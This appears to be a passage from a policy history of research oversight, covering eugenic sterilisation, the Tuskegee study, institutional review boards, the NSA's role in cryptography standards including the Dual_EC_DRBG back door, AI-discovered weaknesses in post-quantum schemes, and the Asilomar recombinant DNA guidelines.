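Others attacked the arithmetic of sterilisation. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett asked how long it would take to work if feeble-mindedness really came from a single recessive gene, as many eugenicists believed. Only people with two copies of the gene would have the condition. If 1 person in 100 has it, the gene's frequency, q, is 0.1, and another 18 in 100 carry one copy without any sign of it. Sterilising everyone with the condition leaves those carriers to pass the gene on, so after n generations its frequency has fallen only to q/(1 + nq). Cutting the condition to 1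 in 1,000 would take 22 generations, and cutting it to 1 in 10,000 would take 90, or more than 2,000 years.

Supporters of sterilisation used the same formula. It gives the largest drop, about 17 percent, in the first generation, and the statistician Ronald Fisher argued in 1924 that this was well worth having. Supporters lost the argument over the theory itself in the 1930s. In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association found no sound scientific basis for compulsory sterilisation. The Carnegie Institution, which paid for the Eugenics Record Office, closed it at the end of 1939 after outside reviewers judged its family records useless for studying heredity.

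North Carolina did most of its sterilising after that. Under its first law, passed in 1929, four officials had to approve each order after reading the patient's medical and family history, according to NCpedia, an online encyclopedia of the state. The state's supreme court struck the law down in 1933 because it gave people no adequate appeal. The replacement added notice, a hearing and a right of appeal, according to a University of Vermont summary. The legislature also set up a five-member Eugenics Board to rule on every case, including those of people who had never been in an institution. In February 1951 the board authorised 42 operations, a record for one month, as a local newspaper preserved by DigitalNC reported.

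North Carolina sterilised about 7,600 men, women and children between 1929 and 1974, most of them without their consent, according to a state task force report published by the North Carolina Department of Administration. The number of operations on minorities rose once they could claim welfare. BioEdge's *North Carolina has a bit part in the dark history of genocide* describes a Duke University study of some 2,100 authorisations, which concluded that the programme aimed to reduce the number of Black residents who were out of work. Across the country, states sterilised almost 70,000 people, about a third of them in California, according to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*.

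Officials in the 1920s therefore had little need to distort genetics, since they could find well-known scientists who agreed with them. By 1951, however, they had been ignoring the specialists for fifteen years. The hearings and appeals that the court demanded in 1933 did not stop them. The people who came before the board had little public influence, and none of its members was responsible for representing them. NCpedia attributes the end of sterilisation programmes to civil rights and women's groups in the 1960s and 1970s. North Carolina abolished its board in 1977.

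### The Tuskegee study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. The service's doctors, working with the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college, wanted to record how the disease progresses untreated. They planned to watch the men for less than a year, but then decided to continue until the men died and they could perform autopsies.

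The doctors did not tell the men that they had syphilis. They said they were treating "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and handed out aspirin and tonics. They described painful spinal taps, which were purely diagnostic, as a special free treatment. Families who agreed to an autopsy received money for the burial. Some of the men had received small doses of the older drugs at the start, too little to cure them but enough to spoil the study as a record of untreated disease.

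Doctors had identified penicillin as the standard treatment for syphilis by 1943. The Public Health Service did not offer it to the men in the Tuskegee study, and it asked local doctors and the draft board not to treat them either. The historian James Jones wrote in *Bad Blood* (1981) that at least 28 of the men, and perhaps as many as 100, had died of complications of syphilis by 1969.

The Public Health Service published about a dozen articles on the Tuskegee study in medical journals from 1936 onwards, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission hid its radiation experiments on people. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a young heart specialist in Detroit, read one of the articles and wrote to say he was astonished that doctors would let patients with a treatable disease go untreated. He received no reply. Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the service in San Francisco, objected in 1966 and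 again in 1968.

Buxtun's second letter led the service's Communicable Disease Center to gather a panel in February 1969, made up almost entirely of doctors, to decide whether to continue the study. One member argued for treating the men. The others thought that treatment would do the men little good so late, or that the study was too valuable to lose, and it continued. For three years the service had required universities receiving its grants to have a committee review their experiments on people, but nobody applied that rule to the service's own study.

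Buxtun gave his documents to a reporter. Jean Heller of the Associated Press published the story on 25 July 1972, and the government ended the study that autumn, seven years after Schatz's letter and forty after the study began. Officials had known the facts throughout, so faster reporting within the service would not have helped. Schatz and one member of the 1969 panel, both doctors, had objected, but the study ended only after Buxtun, who was not a doctor, went to the press.

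### How a review board works

Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974, just under two years after Heller's article, which is quick for a law that created a new kind of institution. Any organisation seeking federal health money for research on people had to set up an institutional review board. The Act also created a commission, whose *Belmont Report* of 1979 based research ethics on respect for persons, doing good and avoiding harm, and justice in choosing who bears the risks. In 1991 federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule.

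*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes how the boards work. A board has at least five members of varied backgrounds, and none may review a project in which they have a conflict of interest. The researcher submits the consent form and a protocol, which sets out what will happen to the participants. The board checks that the study keeps risks as low as it can, selects participants fairly, and tells them enough to decide whether to take part. It can approve the protocol, require changes or reject it.

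How much scrutiny a study receives depends on its risk. If the risk is greater than people face in daily life or in a routine medical examination, a majority of the board, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to review the study, and the board must review it again at least once a year. A single experienced member can approve many low-risk studies, a process known as expedited review. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt.

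A study like Tuskegee would fail at almost every step of this procedure. But boards depend on the institutions around them, which exposes them to capture. Most belong to the university or hospital whose researchers they review. Others are independent and earn a fee for each review. The independent boards' share of research on experimental drugs rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, while private equity firms helped to merge them into fewer companies.

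GAO tested the independent boards in 2009 by inventing a medical device and sending a protocol for it to three of them. One board approved the protocol and later closed. GAO also registered a board that did not exist with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that oversees boards. OHRP officials said they did not check whether such registrations were true.

OHRP still inspects very few boards. It averaged seven inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, with three or four staff responsible for compliance, while more than 1,600 organisations ran boards under its authority. At that rate it would need over two centuries to visit each organisation once. The Food and Drug Administration carries out about 133 inspections a year. After GAO's report, it found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards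 it chose to inspect. It told GAO that it would inspect independent boards at least every five years.

### Whether boards protect anyone

Researchers have studied review boards for decades without establishing how well they protect participants. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, examined 43 studies of American boards. Many described how boards were organised and how differently they behaved, but none measured that protection. Nicholls and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, reviewed 198 papers from a wider field. About three-quarters assessed administrative processes, and only seven involved people who had taken part in research.

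*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises the best evidence on how review boards work, a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases. In half of the cases they did not compare the risks with the benefits, a central part of their job. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21 percent of reviews did not discuss how to reduce it. Panels may have considered some questions without discussing them aloud, but they clearly emphasised paperwork.

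Boards also treat identical studies differently. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one low-risk study of hospital care through 14 American boards. Twelve used expedited review and two held a full meeting, and 11 of the 14 sites had to obtain written consent. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports that researchers who submitted a single protocol for observing patients with brain injuries waited anywhere from one day to nearly a year. These boards cannot all have been applying the same standard, and nobody knows which came closest to the right one.

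Delay is easier to measure, though the figures often include time that has little to do with the board. Patel and colleagues found that boards took 14 days on average to approve the study, after local investigators had spent 45 days preparing to submit it. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026), Joshua Pearce, an engineering professor in Canada, makes the strongest recent case that delay kills. He argues that board members face blame if a volunteer comes to harm but face no consequences when a patient dies waiting for a trial. He wants terminally ill patients to set their own limits on risk and boards to inform them. However, much of his evidence concerns the approval of drugs for sale, which boards do not decide.

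Min-Fu Tsan objected that Pearce had no data showing that boards delay trials. Pearce answered in *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* (2026) with several studies. One found a median of 216 days between a project's kickoff call and its approval by a central board, though that includes the researchers' own preparation. His best example is an experiment in which a redesigned process cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8. If a board can save time by reorganising itself, that time was probably not protecting anyone. But nobody has a good estimate of the total burden. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review, concluded that the burden was real but that the evidence was too thin to say how large it was.

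### The checklist case

The most famous dispute over review boards began with a successful project to reduce the bloodstream infections that intensive-care patients catch from catheters in large veins. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, worked with the Michigan hospital association to introduce five simple precautions, such as washing hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed, and checklists to make sure that staff followed them. *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) compared infection rates before and after.

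AHRQ's *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* summarises the results of the study, which the federal agency funded. The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The drop was very large, but the study had no comparison group, so other improvements in the hospitals may explain part of it.

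After receiving a complaint, OHRP (2007) found in a letter of 19 July 2007 that the project was research on human subjects and that the researchers had carried it out without proper review or consent. The Johns Hopkins board had exempted it under a provision for existing data and records. OHRP pointed out that the board received the application in September 2003, but the hospitals only began collecting the data in March 2004. The university replied that the hospitals were improving their care, not doing research. OHRP answered that a project can be both, and noted that the published article described a prospective study with stated hypotheses. It counted both the patients and the hospital staff as subjects.

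This reading of the rules was defensible, but its consequences were less so. By November Johns Hopkins had told Pronovost to stop all work on the project. According to the OHRP letter to the Michigan association, participating hospitals had been advised to suspend all related activities until a board approved them. Johns Hopkins also began auditing its other projects for improving care. A critic writing for the Society of Hospital Medicine complained that Pronovost's team now needed approval from 70 Michigan boards.

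After the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande attacked the decision in *The New York Times*, OHRP said in January 2008 that it had never prohibited hospitals from using the checklist to improve care, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. Its letters did concern research, but a hospital told to suspend "all activities" could easily have read them as covering patient care too.

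The case closed on 14 February 2008. In its letter to the Michigan association, OHRP (2008) accepted that the hospitals were now using the precautions only as ordinary care, so the work no longer needed a board's review. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. The Johns Hopkins board had already approved the project on 4 January. "We checked a different box, and it was quickly approved," Pronovost said in Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*.

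After seven months of letters, the project ended up roughly where one more tick on a form would have put it in 2003. Nobody has shown that a patient in Michigan caught an infection because of the pause. The harm more likely fell on other projects to improve care. Pronovost told Foubister, who wrote about the case for the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, that many of these had stalled while hospitals tried to understand the ruling. Two groups of experts disagreed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about whether the rules had applied at all.

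### Eight years to revise the rules

By the time the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) formally asked for ideas in July 2011, officials knew that the Common Rule handled low-risk research badly. The process that followed shows how long a regulator can take even when few people oppose its goal.

| Step | Date | Months since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| HHS asks the public about possible changes | July 2011 | 0 |
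| Agencies publish a proposed rule | September 2015 | 50 |
| Agencies issue the final rule | January 2017 | 66 |
| Most of the changes take effect | January 2019 | 90 |
| Studies at several institutions must use a single board | January 2020 | 102 |

The changes were due to start in January 2018, but the agencies postponed them twice. More than a dozen agencies had to agree on one text, which explains some of the delay. The Food and Drug Administration has separate regulations, and it proposed matching changes only in September 2022, almost six years after Congress told it to align the two sets of rules.

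The final rule exempted more kinds of research and ended yearly reviews for many low-risk studies. It left out an exclusion the agencies had proposed in 2015 for projects that improve hospital care, which would have covered many cases like Pronovost's. The agencies also considered a central database of injuries and other adverse events in research, which might have allowed comparisons between boards, but dropped it after many commenters doubted that the figures would be valid.

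The single-board requirement targeted the worst known source of delay, and Tsan thinks it solved the problem. Pearce cites later studies in which researchers found that it had often shifted the work without reducing it, because local institutions kept doing their own checks. The requirement also does not apply to most industry-funded trials.

### An unmeasured benefit

No American study like Tuskegee is known to have started since 1974. Boards surely deserve some of the credit, because a scientist planning such a study would now have to describe it to people who can refuse it. But journalists, lawyers and patients also became far less deferential to doctors in the same years, and a ban on research without consent might have achieved much of the effect without committees. Boards have also missed dangers. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study that a Johns Hopkins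 board had approved.

The critics have a stronger case about the burden of review, especially for low-risk research and studies at many sites. This supports lighter review of such studies more than it supports abolishing boards. It is as hard to show that boards caused the deaths Pearce attributes to delay as it is to show that they prevented abuses.

Review boards could be tested by sending them mock protocols with known ethical flaws and counting how many each board catches. GAO suggested this and other methods in 2023. HHS consulted advisers, who discussed several of the methods in public meetings, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented although HHS had adopted none of them. In December 2025 HHS told GAO that staff cuts at OHRP would slow the work of choosing which boards to inspect.

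## Cryptography standards and the US National Security Agency

When the US government began setting encryption standards in the 1970s, hardly anyone outside the National Security Agency could judge whether a code was secure, whereas a hospital's review board can read the protocols it has to judge. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, because a code that protects bank transfers will protect a submarine's orders equally well.

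The National Security Agency (NSA) makes the codes that protect American government communications and breaks those of other countries. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, writes standards that federal agencies must follow and that companies around the world tend to copy. It now also houses the government's AI testing centre. NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. In the early 1970s it had almost no cryptographers, so it asked the NSA for help.

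An agency that reads foreign messages benefits when foreigners use weak codes. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, but Congress had written it into public law. The NSA worked in secret, so outsiders could not tell which of its two jobs it was doing when it gave advice.

### The 56-bit key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked for an encryption method that government and business could share. IBM offered one, and the bureau sent it to the NSA for evaluation. The bureau published the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. Its key was 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion (2^56) different keys. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all, and an earlier IBM cipher had used 128 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every DES key in about a day. An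 intelligence agency could afford such a machine, though few criminals could.

Critics also distrusted the S-boxes, eight tables of numbers central to the cipher. IBM had changed them after the NSA's review, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain the choice of numbers. Some people suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

The Senate's intelligence committee investigated and published a short summary in April 1978. It found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. The public could not check these findings because the evidence stayed secret.

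Outsiders learned more in 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference through the cipher. The attack broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well, and even small changes to the S-boxes made DES much weaker. Don Coppersmith of IBM explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack in 1974, had designed the S-boxes to resist it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. An internal NSA history, declassified years later, records that the agency helped to strengthen the S-boxes, and that it wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 but settled for 56.

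The NSA had therefore strengthened the part of DES that critics found most suspicious, but shortened the key, whose length anyone could measure. This suited the agency, because rivals could not break DES with clever mathematics, but an organisation with enough computers could break it by trying every key. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke it this way in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. NIST withdrew its approval in 2005, according to HS Today's *Federal Partnership for Interoperable Communications (FPIC) Releases the Transition to Advanced Encryption*, 28 years after the standard appeared.

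NIST chose the replacement for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) much more openly. In 1997 it invited designs from anywhere in the world, then published the 15 that qualified so that cryptographers could attack them in public. The winning cipher, designed by two Belgians, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001, and nobody has come close to breaking the full version.

### The letter to researchers

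In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that speakers at its cryptography conferences might be breaking arms export rules, which covered encryption. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA. Hellman was due to speak at one of these conferences that October with two of his students. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend a professor but less sure that they could protect students, so Hellman read out the students' papers while they stood beside him. The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

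The next year the NSA itself obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The order barred him from discussing his invention, but the government lifted it within weeks, after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise, and in 1981 a panel of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes but could not forbid publication. Davida, who was a member of the panel, dissented from the recommendation.

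The arrangement did little damage, because the NSA seldom asked for changes and academic cryptography grew quickly in the 1980s. It also did little to keep research secret. In 1989 the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from 1977, but someone with a review copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### Export controls and the Clipper chip

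Until the end of 1996, American law classed most encryption products as munitions. A company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad, and the department relied on the NSA's advice. From 1992 the department readily approved some products with 40-bit keys, which take 1/65,536 as much work to break as DES. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 ordinary workstations to break a message protected by the 40-bit version of the Netscape web browser in eight days.

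In 1994 the State Department decided that export rules allowed a textbook containing encryption programs to leave the country, but not a disk holding the same programs. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The customs investigation that followed lasted three years and ended in January 1996 without charges.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish a short encryption program, and learned that he needed a licence. He sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code is speech and that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so Bernstein's famous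 victory left no binding appeals ruling.

The Clinton administration tried to give people strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls using an 80-bit key and a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key in two halves, one at NIST and one at the Treasury, and the police could obtain both with legal authorisation. When NIST asked for comments on making the system a standard, 320 people and organisations replied, and two were in favour. NIST adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could forge the field that identified the chip to the police, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it. The phones had few buyers other than the FBI.

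The government had a serious case for controlling encryption exports. American firms dominated software, so if they built strong encryption into everything they sold, the NSA would lose much of its ability to monitor hostile governments and terrorists. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, most of whose members had security clearances and heard secret briefings, accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption. But it concluded that wider use would do more good than harm, and recommended loosening the controls in steps. It also thought the public could debate the policy properly without the classified material.

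In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which has since applied export controls to AI models. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits. Browser encryption had come into general use in 1995, so the delay for browsers sold abroad was about five years. Foreign companies filled some of the gap. A 1999 George Washington University study counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

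The controls explain only part of the long wait for an encrypted web. Patton and Schwabe (2025) say in *Prepping for post-quantum* that widespread adoption began after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed mass surveillance in 2013. In the 13 years before that, most websites could have used strong encryption but did not. But weak export keys remained a security problem long after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers found that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted them, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them.

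### The random-number generator

Congress tried to reduce the NSA's influence with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which put NIST in charge of standards for unclassified government systems. But the act also told NIST to draw on the NSA's advice, and NIST still had few cryptographers of its own. NIST's dependence on the NSA led to its worst failure, the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, but computers are bad at producing unpredictable numbers. A computer collects a little real randomness, for example from the timing of keystrokes, and a generator stretches it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. In each round it computes an output from the state and replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, and therefore any keys made from those outputs.

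Dual_EC_DRBG used two published constants, P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, where one can "multiply" a point by a whole number. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. If the state is *s*, each round goes like this:

1. Compute *s*Q. Its x-coordinate, minus the first 16 bits, is the output.
2. Compute *s*P. Its x-coordinate is the next state.

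Now suppose that whoever picked the constants first chose a secret number *d* and set P = *d*Q. Then

*d* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*d*Q) = *s*P.

The output reveals nearly all of *s*Q, and *s*P gives the next state. An insider who knows *d* and sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, multiply each candidate point by *d*, and use the next output to check which one is right. The insider can then predict the outputs that follow. If P and Q were ordinary numbers, such as 30 and 10, anyone could divide and find that *d* is 3, but nobody can do the equivalent division on an elliptic curve of this size.

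Some *d* connects any two such points on the curve, and inspecting P and Q cannot show whether anybody knows it. Designers usually remove this doubt by deriving their constants from a public procedure that leaves them no choice. In 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q had come from. Another person drafting the standard replied that the NSA had rejected the idea of a publicly checkable Q and that he was not allowed to discuss it in public. NIST still published the generator in June 2006 as one of four in its standard, though it was far slower than the other three.

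In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed at a conference that anyone who knew *d* could predict the generator's future output from about 32 bytes of its past output. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d*. The security writer Bruce Schneier publicized the warning that November and advised people not to use the generator. NIST kept it in the standard. Users could in theory generate their own constants, but a product that needed government certification had to use the published ones.

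In September 2013, newspapers working from Snowden's documents reported that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included weakening commercial encryption, and that the agency had become the "sole editor" of the 2006 standard. Within days, NIST told people to stop using the generator.

| What happened | Date | Months since the public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Shumow and Ferguson describe the possible back door | August 2007 | 0 |
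| Newspapers report on the Snowden documents; NIST advises against the generator | September 2013 | 73 |
| NIST removes it from the draft standard | April 2014 | 80 |
| The revised standard appears without it | June 2015 | 94 |

The withdrawal came six years and eight months after the warning and nearly ten years after Kelsey's question. NIST had known since 2007 that a back door was possible, but it acted only in 2013, when leaked documents gave it a reason to doubt the NSA's intentions.

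NIST then asked seven outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review its work. In their reports of July 2014, they urged NIST to hire more cryptographers and to develop its standards more openly. They accepted that it could keep consulting the NSA if it was able to judge the agency's advice and reject it. In 2015, Michael Wertheimer, a former research director at the NSA, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after researchers found the possible trapdoor. The NSA has never admitted to having *d*, so the case against it is circumstantial, though very strong.

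The generator also shows why a back door for one agency endangers everyone. Juniper Networks, a network equipment maker, had used it in its firewalls with its own Q. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found unauthorised code in them, and researchers worked out that somebody had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Whoever did so could probably decrypt traffic through those firewalls.

### HAWK

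NIST chose its next major standards in the open. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, will break the public-key codes that now protect the internet, so NIST began preparing replacements in 2016. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reported that the first three came out in August 2024, after about eight years of work that included a six-year public competition. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where the shortest distance between points is very hard to find.

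In 2022 NIST asked for additional schemes for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. One candidate was HAWK, a lattice scheme with small keys and signatures. It reached the third round on 14 May 2026 (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Van Gent and Pulles had already proved in *HAWK* (2025) that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve its security, measured in bits. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers. Nobody had found such a symmetry, and NIST had asked for more scrutiny of the underlying assumption.

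Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a weakness in HAWK, a NIST candidate. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not a specialist in lattices. Straznickas and Weis (2026) report in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attack on the smaller of the two versions meant for real use requires searching a lattice of only 257 dimensions, down from 1,024. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) estimates that this cuts the attack from 2^150 operations to 2^108, about four trillion times fewer. An attack of that size is still far beyond any computer, but the researchers recovered a key from a small practice version in a few hours.

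Anthropic published the attack on HAWK on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). The evaluation actually took longer, because Anthropic had told the designers in June. They could have restored HAWK's security by roughly doubling the size of its keys, but its small size was its main appeal.

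Comparing 17 hours with Dual_EC_DRBG's 80 months makes the modern system look better than it should. Nobody was using HAWK, so withdrawing it affected no users. HAWK's designers also had working code to check, while the 2007 warning about Dual_EC_DRBG showed only that a back door was possible. But NIST could have dropped Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 with little disruption, since the same document included three better generators. The NSA wanted to keep it, and nobody with comparable influence was defending HAWK.

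### The lattice papers

Anthropic's next results concerned the mathematics behind standards that companies had already started to use. It shared them privately with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Rumours got out over the Thanksgiving weekend. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* recounts that Elon Musk wrote he had heard a leading AI company had cracked RSA, the encryption that protects many bank accounts. On 29 November a group of 21 cryptographers launched a website under the name Cryptography Incident Review Group, without saying what the incident was.

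The four papers appeared on the evening of 30 November, and the group published its assessment the same night. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its running time grows more slowly with key size than that of any earlier method, but it becomes faster only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. The group found that at the sizes in use, it needs more computing than previously known attacks. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The group expected the attack to improve. It advised people to continue moving to the new standards and to combine codes that rest on different mathematics.

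NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It also said it would bring forward the retirement of older codes that quantum computers could break, but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

The response was quick partly because the methods were open. NIST had published ML-KEM and ML-DSA in full, and Anthropic supplied proofs that a computer could check, so the cryptographers did not have to trust either organization. Checking takes much longer without such help. A July attack on a shortened version of AES needed too much computation to run, and two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month confirming it. The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green argued in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that checking is now the bottleneck, because AI models are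 better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones.

Twenty years of open competitions had also built up a community of experts who attack lattice schemes for a living, most of them outside government. In April 2024, Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, announced a quantum algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography. These experts found the error in eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). NIST's own staffing is weaker. One official told CyberScoop that the agency would be much further along with its queue for testing cryptographic products if it had not recently lost people.

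Finally, the panel had to answer only whether the attack reduces the number of operations needed to break the standards at the sizes people use. The National Research Council's committee had no comparable measure for weighing the NSA's losses against everyone else's security.

Even so, some experts criticized the delay. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* that Anthropic had little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had a draft, asked in The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Two weeks of private review is short, and it explains why the panel could respond on the night of publication. But Anthropic could have prevented most of the panic, without revealing anything confidential, by saying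 that no system in use was at risk.

The newer discoveries are harder to judge. On 2 December the White House's cyber office, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) noted that they did not say which systems were affected. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes the findings to OpenAI and Anthropic and says that they are separate from the lattice papers.

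Outsiders have to take the NSA's word, as they did over the S-boxes in 1978. Secrecy is easier to defend this time, because publishing a weakness in a code that banks rely on would help thieves before the banks could replace it. The agencies' advice is also safer to follow than the NSA's advice on Dual_EC_DRBG was, because they recommend published standards that independent cryptographers have spent years trying to break.

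## Research on dangerous microbes, from Asilomar to the 2025 funding order

While the NSA kept what it knew about codes secret, the biologists who had learned to splice genes publicly warned of a possible danger before any official had noticed it. People who think scientists can regulate themselves often cite what followed as their best example.

### The pause on gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, joins genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, feared that tumour genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists use every day and that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not promise that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiments.

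By the summer of 1973 other laboratories were moving genes between organisms, and worried colleagues turned to the National Academy of Sciences. Berg gathered a small group, which published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The group asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

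About 150 scientists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Most participants wanted to resume work under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that laboratories match their precautions to the estimated risk, start strict, and adjust as they learned more. It sorted experiments into four levels of risk and deferred a few, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. It also acknowledged that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside, and called for research to find out.

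The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this work, turned the recommendations into guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter. Because the guidelines were a condition of NIH grants rather than a law like the Delaney Clause, NIH could change them without an act of Congress. An advisory committee proposed amendments, NIH published them for comment, and its director decided whether to adopt them.

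NIH soon used this freedom. In 1977 specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic, and in December 1978 NIH thoroughly revised its guidelines. Over the next few years it handed more decisions to local committees and exempted whole classes of experiments, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes. By 1982 the committee was running out of work on laboratory safety. These decisions were close to the easily corrected kind that Collingridge recommended.

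The National Library of Medicine, which is part of NIH, calls the guidelines effective. They were inexpensive and flexible. But the danger turned out to be small, so nobody learned whether the committee would have kept the restrictions in place if the research had proved dangerous and its own profession had wanted to continue.

The arrangement also had weaknesses. NIH paid for the research it policed, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done, and at first nearly all the committee's members were scientists. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged it and added people from outside science. NIH's main sanction was withdrawing grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval, he lost some of his grants. This sanction did not apply to companies that took no NIH money, though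 most biotechnology firms followed the guidelines voluntarily.

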